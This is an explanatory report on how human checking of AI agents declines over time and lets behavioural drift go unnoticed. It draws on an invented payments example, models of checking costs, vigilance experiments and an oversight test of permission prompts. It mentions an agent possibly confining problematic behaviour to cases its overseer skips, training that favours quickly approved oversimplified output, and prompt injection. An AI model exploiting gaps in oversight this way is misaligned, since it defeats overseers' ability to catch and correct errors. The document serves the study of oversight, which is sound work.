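# Gradual erosion of human verification and the drift of AI system behaviour over time

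## How checking an AI system less can change what it does

People who supervise a dependable machine tend to watch it less closely over time. Much of the early research on this came from aviation and healthcare. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one consequence, the irony of automation. The more a machine can do by itself, the less practised and less informed its human operator becomes, and the worse the operator copes when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's point to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions toward a goal over several steps, such as running commands or sending payments.

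Agents have to interpret their instructions, which older automation mostly did not. An autopilot, for example, holds the altitude that the pilot has set. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classic studies of supervision dealt with trained operators of fixed-function machines, whereas ordinary users now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. Such instructions leave gaps that the agent has to fill with some interpretation. If nobody checks that interpretation, it can become standard practice.

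### An invented example

Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler connects an AI agent to its bank account. The agent's only instruction is to pay routine invoices and pass anything else to the accounts clerk. Purchases above €5,000 need a manager's signature. Everyone at the firm takes "routine" to mean a small, expected bill from a known supplier, but nobody writes that down.

For six weeks the clerk verifies every payment by matching the invoice to an order and comparing the account number with the one on file. Verification, or checking, means that a person examines an AI system's output or proposed action closely enough to catch an error; clicking "approve" alone does not count. After 400 payments, the clerk has found nothing to correct. Other work is piling up, so in week seven the clerk starts verifying only one payment in ten. The check rate, the share of outputs or actions that someone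 verifies, has fallen from 100% to 10%.

In week eight a supplier bills an €8,000 oven as two invoices of €4,000. Each invoice is under the limit and the supplier is a familiar one, so the agent pays both as routine. Neither lands in the clerk's sample. The agent keeps a log of past payments and consults it when a new invoice resembles an old one, which means that the next split invoice has a precedent. By week twelve there are nine such pairs in the log. Then a supplier of long standing emails to say that it has changed banks. The agent enters the new account number and pays. (Fraudsters send forged notices of exactly this kind, which is why a careful firm phones the supplier first.)

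The company may not have lost any money, since the supplier may really have changed banks and a manager might have approved every oven. But the company now has two de facto rules, which are interpretations that govern a system's behaviour although nobody with authority decided on them. The first is that the €5,000 limit applies to each invoice, even when one purchase produces several, and the second is that a known supplier can redirect its payments by email. A manager who had seen either rule in writing would probably have rejected it.

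### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a system does its job well and people come to trust it more. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described examining a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." As trust grows, people check less often, as the clerk did in the seventh week.

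With fewer checks, the agent's interpretations stand whether or not they are good, because the payment goes through either way. Later work then builds on them. This happens in the agent's log, but people also build on de facto rules. The supplier learns that two small bills get paid sooner than one large bill, and a bookkeeper designs the monthly report around the pairs of bills. Undoing the rule in week twelve would take more work and more awkward phone calls than refusing it in week eight.

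By then the wholesaler's agent has gained more latitude, which is what a system may do without asking, either because it has explicit permission or because nobody stops it. All of the agent's new latitude came from nobody stopping it. After more weeks without trouble, the clerk starts checking only one payment in twenty, which seems reasonable. But a lower check rate hides errors as well as letting them through, so by week twelve "no trouble" mostly means that nobody has complained, whereas in week six it meant that someone had checked 400 payments and found them correct.

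The clerk might also notice a split invoice and let it through because the earlier ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its standards because no harm has followed. This can happen even when the clerk is paying attention, because the clerk has relaxed the standard.

Wang and colleagues describe the same link between expectation and checking, based on their reading of 695 documented incidents. People who are used to an agent's behaviour expect it to continue, and this expectation influences how much they rely on the agent, which checks they drop and how long they leave it unsupervised. Wang and colleagues interpreted incident reports and did not measure how strong the link is.

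Weak checking could also change the model itself, more slowly, through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired overseers approve quickly, and that if a developer counts those approvals as success, training will favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries or oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this loop as a possibility, based on argument and related findings about models that flatter their users, and they report no agent in which it has occurred. The wholesaler's agent would change this way only if its vendor gathered approvals from customers and trained on them.

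The loop continues because errors go unnoticed, so it can be interrupted. A single spot check that lands on a pair of invoices would stop it, and a complaint might too. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues relied on an AI until it cited an article that did not exist, then began verifying again, though the interviews did not establish how long such renewed care lasts.

### Four sources of behavioural drift

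Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what a system does compared with what it was approved to do, whatever the cause. It has at least four possible causes, which need different remedies.

The vendor may update the model, so the wholesaler's agent could interpret "routine" one way in March and another in April even if the wholesaler changed nothing. Updates also complicate research on checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it as they gained experience, but the vendors had updated the agents in the meantime, and the study did not directly measure whether the code had improved.

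Context or memory may accumulate. The model stays the same, but it now works from a log with nine split invoices in it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting failure "accumulated behavioral drift" and found it in 56 of their 695 incidents. (The count describes what the press and the public reported. It gives no rate for agents in general.)

Permissions may grow wider than their purpose requires. The same study found this in another 44 incidents, typically because a grant stayed in force after the conditions behind it had changed. Permissions can also be wider than the person granting them realises. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command, and users can write standing rules that let certain commands run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written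 such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules covered everything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. In practice, such a broad rule permits any command, even if the user only wanted to stop confirming harmless scripts.

Finally, the surrounding conditions may change while the system stays the same. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical case in which a usually reliable system is used on a patient unlike those in its training data. It confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy, and the busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Something similar would happen at the wholesaler if a gang started forging bank-change notices in the agent's second year. The agent would handle the emails as it always has, but this previously harmless habit would now send money to thieves.

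Updates, accumulated memory and wider permissions change an AI system or its powers, whereas a change in conditions affects only whether the system's behaviour is still appropriate. So a company that replays last year's invoices through today's agent and compares the results may well detect an update, but the comparison will not reveal a problem if the suppliers or fraudsters have changed.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has drifted at all. If a split invoice had turned up in week two, the wholesaler's agent might have paid it the same way, and the clerk would have caught it. The first pair in week eight may simply be a case that hadn't come up while someone was checking, rather than a sign that the agent had changed. The later pairs are different, because by then the agent had a precedent in the log.

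### Complacency, bias and habituation

Three terms from psychology describe how checking weakens, and writers on AI often run them together.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been reliable. The standard case is the clerk who is busy with the tax return and lets a week of payments go by unopened. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring people's proneness to complacency, defines it more strictly as monitoring an automated system less often than is optimal or normal, with the result that performance fails. By that definition, the clerk's move to checking one payment in ten is complacent only if one in ten was too few, and the wholesaler had never worked out how many would be enough.

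Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. This time the clerk opens the payment, sees that the agent has marked the supplier as known, and doesn't phone to check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the clerk just did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, which is how an inattentive reader would miss the split invoices.

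Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, here to requests for review or approval. After seeing many identical confirmation boxes, people click before they have read the next one. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed users who received permission warnings over three weeks. Adherence fell substantially, but much more slowly among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This difference helps to separate habituation from trust, because a new colour or layout gives the user no new information about whether the software is safe, so a change in trust alone would not explain why it helped.

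In a real office the three are hard to separate. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove it, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If this also holds for people checking AI agents, a memo telling the clerk to be more careful will do little.

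Deciding to check less is different from doing so without noticing. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were skipping the check and thought the task did not merit one. Others noticed only afterwards; one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The same person can do both on different days, and a record of approvals would look the same either way.

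### When checking less stops being reasonable

If the clerk had kept reading every payment for years, the wholesaler would have been paying for both an agent and a clerk to do one job. An agent's good record is a reason to check it less, and the clerk can spend the time saved on paper towel payments checking payments for ovens.

Usage data offer some support for this view. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that oversight does not require approving every action so long as a person can intervene when it matters. But part of the rise in interruptions would occur even if experienced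 users watched no more carefully, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it.

People can approve every request without checking each one. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are surely harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people click by reflex. If the wholesaler's clerk had spent the first six weeks clicking "approve" without opening the invoices, the record of approvals would have looked the same.

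A falling check rate is not in itself a fault. The clerk's mistake was to trust the agent with split invoices and changed bank details on the strength of 400 clean payments that included neither. Those payments were good grounds for trusting it with ordinary bills. Checking less stops being reasonable roughly when new cases stop resembling the ones that earned the trust, and sooner if a mistake would be expensive or would not otherwise be discovered. A double payment for paper towels shows up in the supplier's next statement, but money sent to a forged account may be gone before the real supplier asks where it is.

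How often real supervisors cross that line has to be measured, and most studies cover only one part of the loop. Researchers use formal models to work out when a person would rationally check less, and what then goes unseen. In experiments, they insert known mistakes, called planted errors, among real outputs to measure the miss rate, which is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a human or automated reviewer lets through. When Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, the testers' miss rate was about 86%, though this was a test environment and none of their own projects were at risk. Usage records cover far more people but show only their clicks, while interviews give the reasons people remember for those clicks. Researchers also run AI agents for long stretches to see whether their behaviour shifts. Incident reports document real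 harm, but, as Wang and colleagues note, the interaction between person and agent is among the things they record least consistently. The reports therefore often leave out how closely anyone was checking before things went wrong.

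## Models of why checking declines and why the decline hides errors

An AI agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking than one that often does. A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds what it costs:

*probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if nobody catches it > cost of the check*

Some invented figures for the kitchen equipment wholesaler show how this works. If one ordinary bill in a thousand is wrong, a check catches four errors in five, and a missed error costs €300, then each check saves 24 cents on average but takes about €2 of the clerk's time, so it isn't worth doing. But if one notice of changed bank details in fifty is a forgery, and the next payment is €4,000, a phone call that exposes four forgeries in five saves €64 on average, so the clerk should make that call every time.

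The answer also depends on who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result. The worker weighs the effort against a personal stake in the outcome, which may be much smaller than the employer's. If an error loses the wholesaler €4,000, the clerk may lose very little. So even a clerk with an accurate view of the agent may check less than the firm would like.

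In this model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore take a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them, with or without checks. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar jump in one version of its model, where people work at full effort until the AI passes a certain reliability and then abruptly cut back.

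Other models produce a gradual decline. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. A sensible worker stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, *R* minutes to repair, and *L* minutes to clean up after if missed, the worker should not check at all when the error rate is below *k*/(*L* − *R*). Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens checking by the same number of minutes. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up after. The threshold is then about 0.85%, and a tenfold drop in the error rate shortens checking by about 11.5 minutes per draft.

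A better AI does not at first reduce the errors in this worker's output. The worker searches just long enough to bring the share of drafts with a missed error down to 0.85%, whether the AI gets 30% of drafts wrong or 2%, so the improvement only saves time. Quality improves only once the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when the worker no longer checks. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, errors escape in slightly more drafts with the better AI (0.84%) than with the worse one (0.60%).

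That worker knows the AI's error rate. One who believes the AI is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes per task on the same figures, but loses more than that to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. (This holds for an AI that errs in more than 8.5% of drafts.) Believing the AI is ten times less accurate than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the first mistake on an AI reviewer of AI-written briefs. When the reviewer's instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may react differently, and even the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing, whereas the amount of checking changes smoothly in Lijo's model.

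Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who uses an AI and divides limited capacity among projects. As the AI improves, the worker rightly spends less effort on each project and takes on more of them. But a worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range of AI capability, total output falls as the AI improves. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from each improvement, but more slowly.

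### What a clean record proves

All of these calculations need the agent's error rate, which nobody at the wholesaler knows. The clerk has only a record of 400 payments without an error. Statisticians use the rule of three as a rough guide in such cases. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is the highest error rate that would still give the agent a 5% chance of making no errors. At an error rate *p*, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*.

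For 400 payments the bound is 0.75%. By Lijo's figures that would be enough to stop checking, since 352 clean drafts are enough to show an error rate below 0.85%. But the agent makes about 67 payments a week, so its clean record is compatible with one wrong payment every two weeks.

The rule also holds only if the next payment resembles the last 400. None of those was a split invoice, so *n* is zero for split invoices and the record gives no bound. If five of the 400 had involved changed bank details, the upper bound for that kind of payment would be about 45%, however well the agent had handled the other 395. A vendor update that changes the model raises the same problem, because the old model made those 400 payments. Giving the agent more latitude does too. If the wholesaler lets it add new suppliers by itself, 400 payments to existing suppliers do little to predict how it will choose them.

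An agent's actions also aren't always independent. If the 400 payments were ten to each of forty suppliers, and the agent handled each supplier the same way every time, the record is closer to forty independent trials than 400, and the bound rises to about 7%. The agent's log makes this worse, since one bad interpretation can produce nine bad payments.

How much a clean record shows also depends on how thorough the checks were. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when nobody has observed a side effect of a treatment: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The same questions apply to the clerk's record. If a check catches only 40% of errors, 400 clean checks provide about as much evidence as 160 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from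 0.75% to 1.9%.

People can also misjudge a machine because they see the outcomes of only some cases. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision maker, such as a doctor, who can find out whether a machine's advice was right only by acting, for example by ordering a biopsy. Under some conditions the doctor never settles on whether to trust the machine, and sometimes the doctor wrongly concludes that the machine is better.

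### Fewer checks, fewer errors found

When the clerk checks only a sample of payments, the number of errors found depends on how many payments the clerk checks as well as how many errors the agent makes. In a variant of the example, the agent gets 2% of payments wrong from the start and the clerk catches every error. Later the agent's error rate rises to 6%, but by then the clerk is checking only one payment in ten.

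| | Errors per 100 payments | Payments checked per 100 | Chance that a check catches an error | Errors found per 100 payments | Errors missed per 100 payments | Errors found per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early weeks | 2 | 100 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Later, careful checks | 6 | 10 | 100% | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Later, hurried checks | 6 | 10 | 33% | 0.2 | 5.8 | 2 |

A manager who counts the errors that the clerk reports will see them fall from 2 to 0.6 per 100 payments, although the agent is making three times as many errors as before. If the manager takes this as a reason to cut the check rate again, reported errors will fall further.

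Dividing the errors by the number of checks reveals the rise, because 0.6 errors in ten checks is 6%. This works only if the clerk picks payments at random. Choosing the ones that look odd will overestimate the error rate, and choosing the quick ones will probably underestimate it. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could predict what its overseer will skip and confine its problematic behaviour to those cases. Even random sampling takes time to reveal errors, because at a 6% error rate, ten checks will all come up clean 54% of the time.

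The number of errors found per check can also mislead. In the table's last row, the clerk is in a hurry and catches only a third of the errors in the payments checked. The rate is 2% again, the same as when the agent made errors a third as often and the clerk missed none. Checks on real payments alone cannot distinguish a better agent from a worse clerk, which is one reason to use planted errors.

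A similar calculation shows how long a bad rule can survive. If a wrong rule affects a share *f* of outputs, then someone will catch it after about

*1 / (check rate × f × chance that a check catches the error)*

outputs on average. Take a rule that affects 5% of payments. If the clerk checks everything and recognises the mistake 80% of the time, the wait is 1/(1 × 0.05 × 0.8), or 25 payments, which is about two working days at the wholesaler. If the clerk checks 5% of payments and recognises the mistake 40% of the time, the wait is 1/(0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4), or 1,000 payments. That takes fifteen weeks, and by the end the agent will have applied the rule about fifty times, compared with once or twice under full checking. These are averages, and the second rule has a 37% chance of lasting beyond 1,000 payments.

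In the formula, the chance of a catch is fixed, but in practice that chance shrinks if the clerk gets used to split invoices. If everyone who checks has come to share the agent's interpretation, the chance of a catch is zero and no one will find the rule by checking.

Checkers and agents may also find the same cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a result from software engineering to show why this matters. Multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives the share of outputs with an undetected error only if the two rates are unrelated. For example, a tenth of the wholesaler's payments might be unusual. The agent might get 11% of these wrong and 1% of the rest, while the clerk misses 60% of errors in unusual payments and 10% in ordinary ones. Averaged across all payments, the agent's error rate is 2% and the clerk's miss rate is 15%. Multiplying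 these gives 0.3% of payments with an undetected error, but the true figure is 0.75%, because the clerk misses errors more often in the unusual payments, where the agent also errs more often.

Ghanem's main worry is AI systems that check other AI systems built from similar data. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how, if firms rely on such checkers, the share of work that is checked can hold steady while the quality of the work declines, because the checker has the same blind spots as the system that did the work.

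High volume tempts people to use AI checkers, and it can also lower the check rate without any change in trust. If the wholesaler triples its business and the clerk's hours stay the same, the clerk can verify only a third of the earlier share. Better accuracy may not make up for this. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

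### Paying people to stay vigilant

The wholesaler could reward the clerk for accurate payments, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that such rewards become more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

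In the general version, an employer gives a worker an AI assistant that is occasionally wrong. The worker can accept its output or spend effort looking for errors, and more effort catches more of them. The employer cannot observe this effort and bases pay, which can never be negative, on whether the finished work is correct. The worker knows how often the AI errs and chooses the level of effort that gives the best return.

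The wholesaler could encourage proper checking by offering the clerk a bonus for each correct payment. A proper check takes effort that the clerk values at €2, and it catches four errors in five. If the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct payment by 1.6 percentage points, so the bonus must reach €125 to make the check worth the clerk's effort. If the agent improves and gets only 0.2% wrong, the bonus must reach €1,250. The clerk would collect it on almost every payment, though the agent would have got nearly all of them right without the check.

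By the inequality at the start of the section, checking the 2% agent is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than €125, but paying for the checking through an accuracy bonus is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about €7,800. For the 0.2% agent, the two figures are €1,250 and roughly €780,000. If the cost of an error falls between the two figures for an agent, the error is worth catching, but the firm will not pay anyone to catch it.

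Yin and colleagues show that for simple bonuses of this kind, the pay required grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth, but if they reward only accuracy, the pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

This result depends heavily on the ban on negative pay. A €125 fine for each missed error would give the clerk the same incentive, and the firm would seldom have to collect it. But the fine would have to grow as the agent improved, and would soon be more than a clerk could pay. In practice, fear of dismissal may work like a fine, and many people check carefully out of professional pride, which the model leaves out. The model shows that accuracy bonuses are a poor way to buy vigilance, but it does not show that vigilance must disappear.

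According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms facing the paradox may delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last idea predates the paradox. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse joint results because people put in less effort when working with it. Susan Athey and colleagues, in work described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, also warned that giving an AI system too much authority can reduce people's motivation.

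People have more incentive to check if they can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting the AI's work. At the wholesaler, a clerk who knew the AI was likely to fail on bank changes could check a few of those payments and have a real chance of finding an error.

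Yin and colleagues instead propose paying people to catch planted errors. If one payment in twenty contains a planted error and the clerk cannot tell which, a €50 bonus for each one caught makes every check worth its €2 of effort. The clerk earns the bonus on about one payment in 25, so the firm spends about €2 per payment on bonuses, plus the cost of preparing the errors. The agent's own error rate no longer affects the incentive. Their experiments simulated workers who follow the model's assumptions, so it remains open whether real employees would respond this way.

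### How organisations drift

Incentives help only if the clerk can still do the checking. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge concluded that because operators lose practice, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for this effect from work by Singh and colleagues. To keep their skill constant, people must handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, they must handle half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A firm that followed the formula would lose most of the labour savings expected from the AI.

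Bainbridge also noted that automation can hide a developing fault. An automatic controller compensates for a leaking valve, so the readings stay normal until it can compensate no further, and the operator then faces a large problem with little warning. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would hold their attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in; it is even easier to click "approve" without taking in what is being approved.

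In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation's everyday work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the point at which work stops being safe. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, which moves it toward the third. People feel costs and workload every day, but in a system with several layers of protection they may not notice when one layer has gone. At the wholesaler, skipping the phone call saves ten minutes and has no visible effect until a forged notice arrives.

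The military sociologist Scott Snook described a related process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident over northern Iraq. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Over the preceding years, each unit involved had adapted the rules to its own work. For example, helicopters routinely entered the area before the fighters had swept it, although a written order prohibited any aircraft from doing so. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written procedure practical drift. Each adaptation made sense to the people who made it and caused little trouble while the units worked separately. On the day of the accident the units depended on one another, and each expected the others to be following the original rules.

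Practical drift can occur without AI, but an AI agent adds another participant to the process. The wholesaler's bank may assume that someone phones suppliers to confirm changed account numbers, while the clerk assumes that the agent compares the numbers and the agent accepts an email as sufficient confirmation.

### Normalisation of deviance in AI

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines a known danger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, investigated, calculated that the damage left a safety margin, and counted on a second ring as a backup. When more damage appeared on later flights, they studied it and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan found that they had largely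 followed their own procedures in doing so. On the eve of Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the statistics behind the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. That limit applies only to flights in similar conditions, and none of the earlier launches had been as cold.

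The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat language model output as reliable although they know it is not, and drop human oversight because "it worked last time." He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. One of his concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read.

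The comparison with Challenger works well for prompt injection. Companies know about the weakness, as the engineers knew about the O-rings, and give agents more latitude anyway because most days pass without an attack. If anything, the companies have less evidence than NASA did. NASA recovered the boosters after most flights and could measure how badly the rings had burned, but an agent that hasn't been attacked has no damage to inspect.

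The comparison works less well for de facto rules. NASA's engineers had seen the damage, discussed it and formally accepted it, but nobody at the wholesaler has noticed, let alone accepted, that the agent applies the €5,000 limit to each invoice. Snook's practical drift is a closer fit, though even his units knew what they themselves were doing. The wholesaler therefore has to discover the rule before it can correct it, while the shuttle programme needed someone with the authority to hold to the original standard when the evidence of damage came in.

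## Experiments on people who supervise reliable automation

Whether anyone at the wholesaler would discover a bad rule depends partly on how well people notice errors in work that is usually right. Suppose the clerk opens a forged bank-change notice late on a Friday and approves it. The clerk may be tired after two hours of approvals, or may have learned to trust the agent after months of clean payments. Forged notices may also be so rare that even a rested, suspicious clerk would tend to miss one. Writers on oversight often treat these effects as one, but a weekend off would relieve the tiredness without changing the trust, and forgeries would still be rare however rested or suspicious the clerk was.

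Experimenters can pull the effects apart, because they decide how often a machine fails, how rare the errors are and how long people work.

### Steady and changeable automation

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They tested 40 people on a flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer detected and corrected system faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had to notice it. For some participants the computer caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse than the second at noticing the faults the computer missed.

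*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The steady computer caught 14 of them for half of its supervisors and 9 for the other half, while the changeable computer alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the supervisors of the changeable computer caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The supervisors of the steady computer then caught more faults than before, but never as many as the other group.

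Tiredness does not explain this gap, because both groups worked equally long at the same tasks. Rest did not remove it either, since it was still there in the fourth, seventh and tenth blocks, which each opened a new session.

The steady computer's consistency, rather than the rarity of its failures, seems to have made people less watchful. Some people with a steady computer had two failures to catch per block and others had seven, yet their results did not differ significantly. With 24 people spread over four conditions, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The worse of the two steady computers missed 44% of all faults, so its supervisors can hardly have thought it excellent. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this effect of consistency from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when a person first meets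 a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way again.

The effect also appeared only when people had other work to do. When watching for faults was their only task, people in the 1993 study caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A clerk who sets aside an hour just to verify payments may therefore be better placed to catch problems than a programmer who gets a permission request while writing something else.

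### Rare errors

The other classic experiment involved no automation, so people's errors could not have come from trusting it. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial images of luggage, as an airport screener would. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later laboratory work, untrained people have missed 40% or more of targets when they appeared in 10% of images or fewer.

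Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss three ways in which the rarity of targets could cause searchers to miss them. Searchers may give up sooner on each image because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. They may change how much evidence they need before they call something a target. Or their eyes may no longer go first to the features that targets share.

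Boredom may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds have drifted. If so, rarity and inattention are not fully separate causes of missed targets, and a reviewer could lose focus within a session without being tired.

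These results may not fully apply to someone approving an agent's actions. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance research used signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. The simulator's faults were also brief, disappearing after ten seconds if no one noticed them. A permission prompt stays on the screen like a medical image, so a person who misses the danger in one usually had time to read it.

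The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen baggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The data come from game play rather than a controlled experiment, so the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy to reveal an effect.

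The low-prevalence effect does not by itself make a better AI more dangerous. In the luggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer and the share missed rose fourfold, so people would miss about a twelfth as many targets in total. But the effect makes each check less useful. The wholesaler's calculation of when a check pays for itself was based on the clerk catching four errors in five, however rare errors are. If the clerk catches a smaller share as the agent improves, checking stops being worth its cost sooner than calculated.

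### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Tiredness, trust and rarity may all have contributed to the result that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of its automated classifier, an AI check that allows or blocks each action.

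The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier let through. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

By these counts, adding a tester as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If testers had caught the 116 commands the classifier missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of them, not 6. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too. Ghanem's warning about checkers with overlapping blind spots mainly concerned pairs of AI systems, but it seems to apply to a person and a classifier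 as well.

Most of the misses had little to do with session length. Testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. At that rate, the whole group would have missed about 874 commands. It actually missed 910, so whatever built up during the sessions accounts for about 4% of the misses. The rest could reflect testers' existing clicking habits, trust in coding agents, trouble recognising a dangerous command, or indifference to what happened in a test environment.

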